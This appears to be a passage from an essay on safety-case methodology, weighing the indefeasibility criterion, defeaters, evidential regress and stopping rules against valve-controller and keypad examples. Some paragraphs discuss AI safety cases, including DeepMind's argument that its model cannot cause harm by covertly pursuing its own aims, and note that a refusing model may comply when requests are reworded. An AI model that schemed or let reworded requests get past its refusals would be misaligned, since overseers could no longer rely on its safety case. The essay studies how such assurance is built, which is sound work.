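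Even people who are right cannot reasonably make such a promise, because a misleading defeater, like the story about Tom Grabit's twin, can undermine a correct belief. A plausible but false report about a sound controller could justify delaying approval until somebody has checked the report.

The declaration makes more sense as an estimate of how likely it is that a credible, decisive doubt exists. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones or why. If three out of 100 comparable assurance cases later turned out to have a decisive doubt, the assessors would have some reason to put the chance at about 3%. They should raise that figure if an engineer gives them an envelope, because engineers seldom do this without a reason.

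People can also respond to a doubt without knowing exactly what is wrong. Moeller's *Defeasible Knowledge* (2014) describes a doctor who makes a diagnosis and then realises they have been awake for 36 hours. The doctor has not found a mistake but has a good reason to check the diagnosis. Similarly, assessors should lose confidence if they learn that the analysts used old drawings, even if nobody can name a hazard that the analysts missed.

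The objection therefore rules out a promise that the argument is indefeasible, but not an estimate of how likely that is. The estimate depends on comparing the system with earlier cases, and for a new kind of system there may be none similar enough.

### Where the evidence has to end

A defender of the criterion can answer that every empirical claim faces the same regress. Somebody who measures the pressure in a tank relies on a gauge, on the laboratory that calibrated the gauge, and on the laboratory's own instruments. People stop checking at some point without concluding that the pressure is unknowable. Rushby likewise treats the completeness of a hazard analysis as a claim that rests on evidence about the method, the analysts and their record.

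The regress may also do less damage than it seems to. Suppose the assessors would be 90% confident that no decisive doubt is missing if their evidence about the search is sound, and 50% confident if it is not. If they are only 90% sure that the evidence is sound, their overall confidence is

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%.

If they have the same reservations about the evidence behind that second 90%, their confidence drops to 84.4%. It will never fall below about 83.3%, however many levels they question this way.

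This depends on the 50% figure. Assessors who discover that their evidence is worthless return to the confidence they would have had without it, which might be 50% or more for a familiar kind of system but close to zero for a very strange one. If it is close to zero, their confidence falls to about 0.9ⁿ after n levels, or 35% after ten. The regress is therefore a more serious problem for unfamiliar systems than for familiar ones.

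The comparison with a gauge also has a weakness. A laboratory can test a gauge at a known pressure, but nobody has a real system with a known, complete list of hazards on which to test a hazard analysis. Researchers could hide some hazards in a design and count how many the analysts found, but these would all be hazards somebody had already thought of.

Records of past projects can mislead in a similar way. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that during the Second World War the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its aircraft. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage but 1.11 in the engines. Abraham Wald realised that many planes hit in the engines had not returned, so the engines needed the armour. The record of a hazard analysis has a similar gap. It includes the hazards that analysts found and those that later caused trouble, but omits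 any that everyone missed and that have not yet caused trouble.

For new systems, the evidence may also be less direct. In their work on decision-makers' understanding, Barrett and colleagues compared a fictional robotics company's use of an AI coding agent with a much more uncertain argument from Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found that people need to connect an argument to facts however uncertain the subject is. People may be able to measure the system directly when uncertainty is low, but when it is high they may have to rely on theoretical arguments that need their own support.

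The defence shows that assessors can stop without certainty, but not that they have enough evidence in any particular case. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves write that a hazard analysis "can never be declared perfect", and that people may reasonably be less than fully confident even in an indefeasible claim.

### One doubt is enough to refute the claim

A single counterexample would refute the claim that no decisive doubt remains, but no amount of searching can verify it, just as with "no swan is black". Bloomfield and Rushby compare the role of defeaters to falsification in science and mathematics. On this defence, developers make a definite claim that others can try to prove wrong, and it becomes more credible when capable people try and fail.

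However, a black swan is easier to recognise than a decisive doubt. A reviewer must persuade the assessors that the doubt is credible and could change the decision. Assessors who want to approve the system can dispute both points, as a regulator close to a nuclear operator might do with a high tsunami estimate. The claim may also remain unrefuted because nobody has tried very hard, or because the people who could refute it have not seen the file. An accident could refute it, but too late to protect the people harmed.

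Developers can reduce the first of these problems by saying in advance what would prove them wrong. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that the case state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. The valve controller's developers could commit to withdrawing their case if the valve ever takes more than two seconds to close in a monthly check. This would not cover every possible doubt, but nobody could later dismiss a three-second delay as unimportant.

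### Taking responsibility for the assumptions

Rushby also defends the criterion because it makes developers commit themselves. They must say that their claim holds under the listed assumptions "and this is where we make our stand". He thinks this alerts reviewers and raises the stakes for whoever has to justify the assumptions.

The same can apply to each doubt the developers dismiss. On their defeater cards, Gohar and colleagues ask for both the reasons for a dismissal and the assumptions behind it, such as a belief that the test data are representative. If circumstances change, a reviewer can see which dismissals to reconsider. For example, the developers might dismiss a doubt about cold weather because all the tanks are indoors. If the owner later orders an outdoor tank, a reviewer can find that assumption and reopen the doubt.

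The sceptic complained that developers must eventually stop at something they have not fully justified. Stopping at a written, signed assumption is better than stopping at one nobody has noticed, because other people can object to the written one. But signing an assumption does not make it true, and people who expect blame may protect themselves with wording too vague to test, such as "the system will be used as intended".

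Developers also cannot take responsibility for assumptions they do not know they are making. Gohar and colleagues warn in their taxonomy that overlooked assumptions can lead to false confidence. The keypad developers never wrote down the assumption that nobody would wipe the keys with disinfectant. If they had thought to, they would probably have noticed the problem.

### Limiting the harm instead of completing the list

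Developers can sometimes make unidentified doubts matter less by reducing the possible loss L relative to the benefit B. The probability that a system is unsafe must be below B / (B + L), and reducing L relative to B raises this threshold. For full deployment of the valve controller, the threshold was 1%.

Suppose the developers instead try the controller for a month on a tank of water. The benefit is 0.1, and the worst result is a flooded floor, a loss of 0.1. The threshold is then

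0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 50%.

The assessors now only have to be confident that the controller is more likely to be safe than not. They can use a very rough estimate to allow for doubts they have missed, because a corroded pipe, frozen grease and a fault nobody has imagined would all have the same result, a wet floor.

The developers now claim that no failure can do more than a certain amount of harm, rather than that they found all the hazards. They may still overlook something. Water under pressure can burst a tank and injure somebody, for example, so they might need to lower the pressure or keep people out of the room. But they can often support the limit by measuring something, such as the energy stored in the tank, without having to show how good their analysts are at thinking of hazards.

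This approach is attractive for AI systems, whose hazards are hard to list. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes listing every hazard before operation as infeasible, because people discover new capabilities and risks only in tests that resemble deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says it is also unclear which hazardous events a safety case for a frontier AI system should cover and who should decide.

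*A Structured Approach* suggests building such cases on other kinds of claim. Developers can restrict the data, users or tasks, isolate the system, rely on something it cannot or will not do, or compare its risks with those of a reference system. Some of these limits are much firmer than others. A program on a computer with no network connection cannot send messages over a network, but a model that normally refuses dangerous requests may still comply if someone rewords them. A comparison with an existing system limits only the additional harm, which may not be reassuring if the existing system is already dangerous.

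An argument that rules out one route to harm can leave others open. DeepMind argued that its model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims, but the outside reviewers concluded that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm even without hidden aims.

Limiting the harm works best for trials and for systems that never need to do anything very dangerous. It cannot replace the search for hazards on an airliner, because the aircraft has to carry passengers to be useful, and a crash could kill them all.

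### Rules that anyone can check

Engineers often use simpler stopping rules. A major advantage of these rules is that people who disagree about other things can still agree on whether a team has followed them.

With a fixed checklist, developers stop when they have dealt with every item. This can work well when the list draws on many years of experience, as with the 71 objectives for the most critical aircraft software. A newer list may have obvious gaps. Google DeepMind's safety framework covers risks from misuse, AI research and development, and misalignment, but the outside reviewers point out that it does not cover combinations, such as a person misusing a model that is also misaligned.

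With a budget, people stop when they have spent a set amount of time or money. Those reviewers had about four person-months for the DeepMind case and still had significant points to pursue when the time ran out. A budget is reasonable if people set it by asking what further investigation is worth. If they set it by counting back from the launch date, spending it shows nothing about the remaining doubts.

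A team can also stop when a round of review finds nothing new. To judge how much such a round is worth, let C be the claim that no decisive doubt is missing, E₁ the fact that the first round found none, and E₂ the fact that the second round found none. A formula that Bloomfield and Rushby use for evidence in general gives

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

If C is true, the second round is certain to find no decisive doubt, so the numerator on the right-hand side is 1. Finding none therefore adds most when people expected the second round to find one.

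Suppose the assessors are 80% confident of C after the first round, and the same reviewers then look again. If they missed a decisive doubt the first time, they might have only a 10% chance of finding it now. The probability that they find nothing is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 98%, so finding nothing raises confidence only to 0.8 / 0.98, or about 82%. Reviewers with different experience might have a 60% chance of finding what the others missed, in which case finding nothing would raise confidence from 80% to about 91%. Both results satisfy the rule, although the second is much stronger evidence for C.

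Following all of these rules does not guarantee that the list of doubts is complete. The keypad developers could have finished a checklist, spent their budget and held two reviews that found nothing new, and still not thought of disinfectant.

### Indefeasibility as a goal

It seems sensible to combine the two approaches, with indefeasibility as the goal and simpler rules as tests of progress towards it. Criminal courts do something similar. In many countries, jurors may convict only if they have no reasonable doubt. Nobody can measure reasonable doubt, but rules about evidence, witnesses and appeals make a sound verdict more likely.

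Bloomfield and Rushby seem to have a similar arrangement in mind. Because indefeasibility is so demanding, they recommend assessing a case from four perspectives: the logic of the argument, the probabilities, the defeaters and the risks of any residual doubts. Exploring defeaters is the most direct of these ways to discover what is missing. However, the 2024 report on defeaters by Bloomfield and colleagues leaves systematic methods of searching for them to a separate document. Without such methods, developers have a goal and several ways to organise what they already know, but little guidance on how to find what they have missed.

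If other rules do the testing, the sceptic may ask why developers need the criterion at all, since they could just try to find all the defeaters. Goodenough describes an eliminative argument as one that "identifies all sources of doubt". Similarly, Barrett and colleagues consider a frontier AI safety case incomplete until every potential defeater has been dismissed or accepted as a residual doubt.

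Developers who try to find every defeater will never finish, because somebody can always suggest another unlikely one, such as a meteorite strike. The indefeasibility criterion improves on that goal. Developers can ignore doubts that are not credible and leave credible ones open if these could not change the decision, even together. They must also treat completeness as a claim that needs evidence, so they have to explain how they searched as well as what they found.

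The criterion does not specify how much searching is enough, so the sceptic is right that, on this point, it restates the completeness problem without solving it. Assessors can often use it to show that a team has stopped too early, but not to prove that a team has done enough.

The condition can still change what assessors do. Suppose the valve controller's team has finished its checklist, spent its budget and held a review that found nothing new. Somebody then notices that half the tanks will stand outdoors and that no reviewer has worked on an outdoor system. The team has broken no rule and nobody has named a specific doubt, but the assessors can no longer be justifiably confident that no doubt has been overlooked. They should therefore not declare the case indefeasible until somebody with outdoor experience has examined it.
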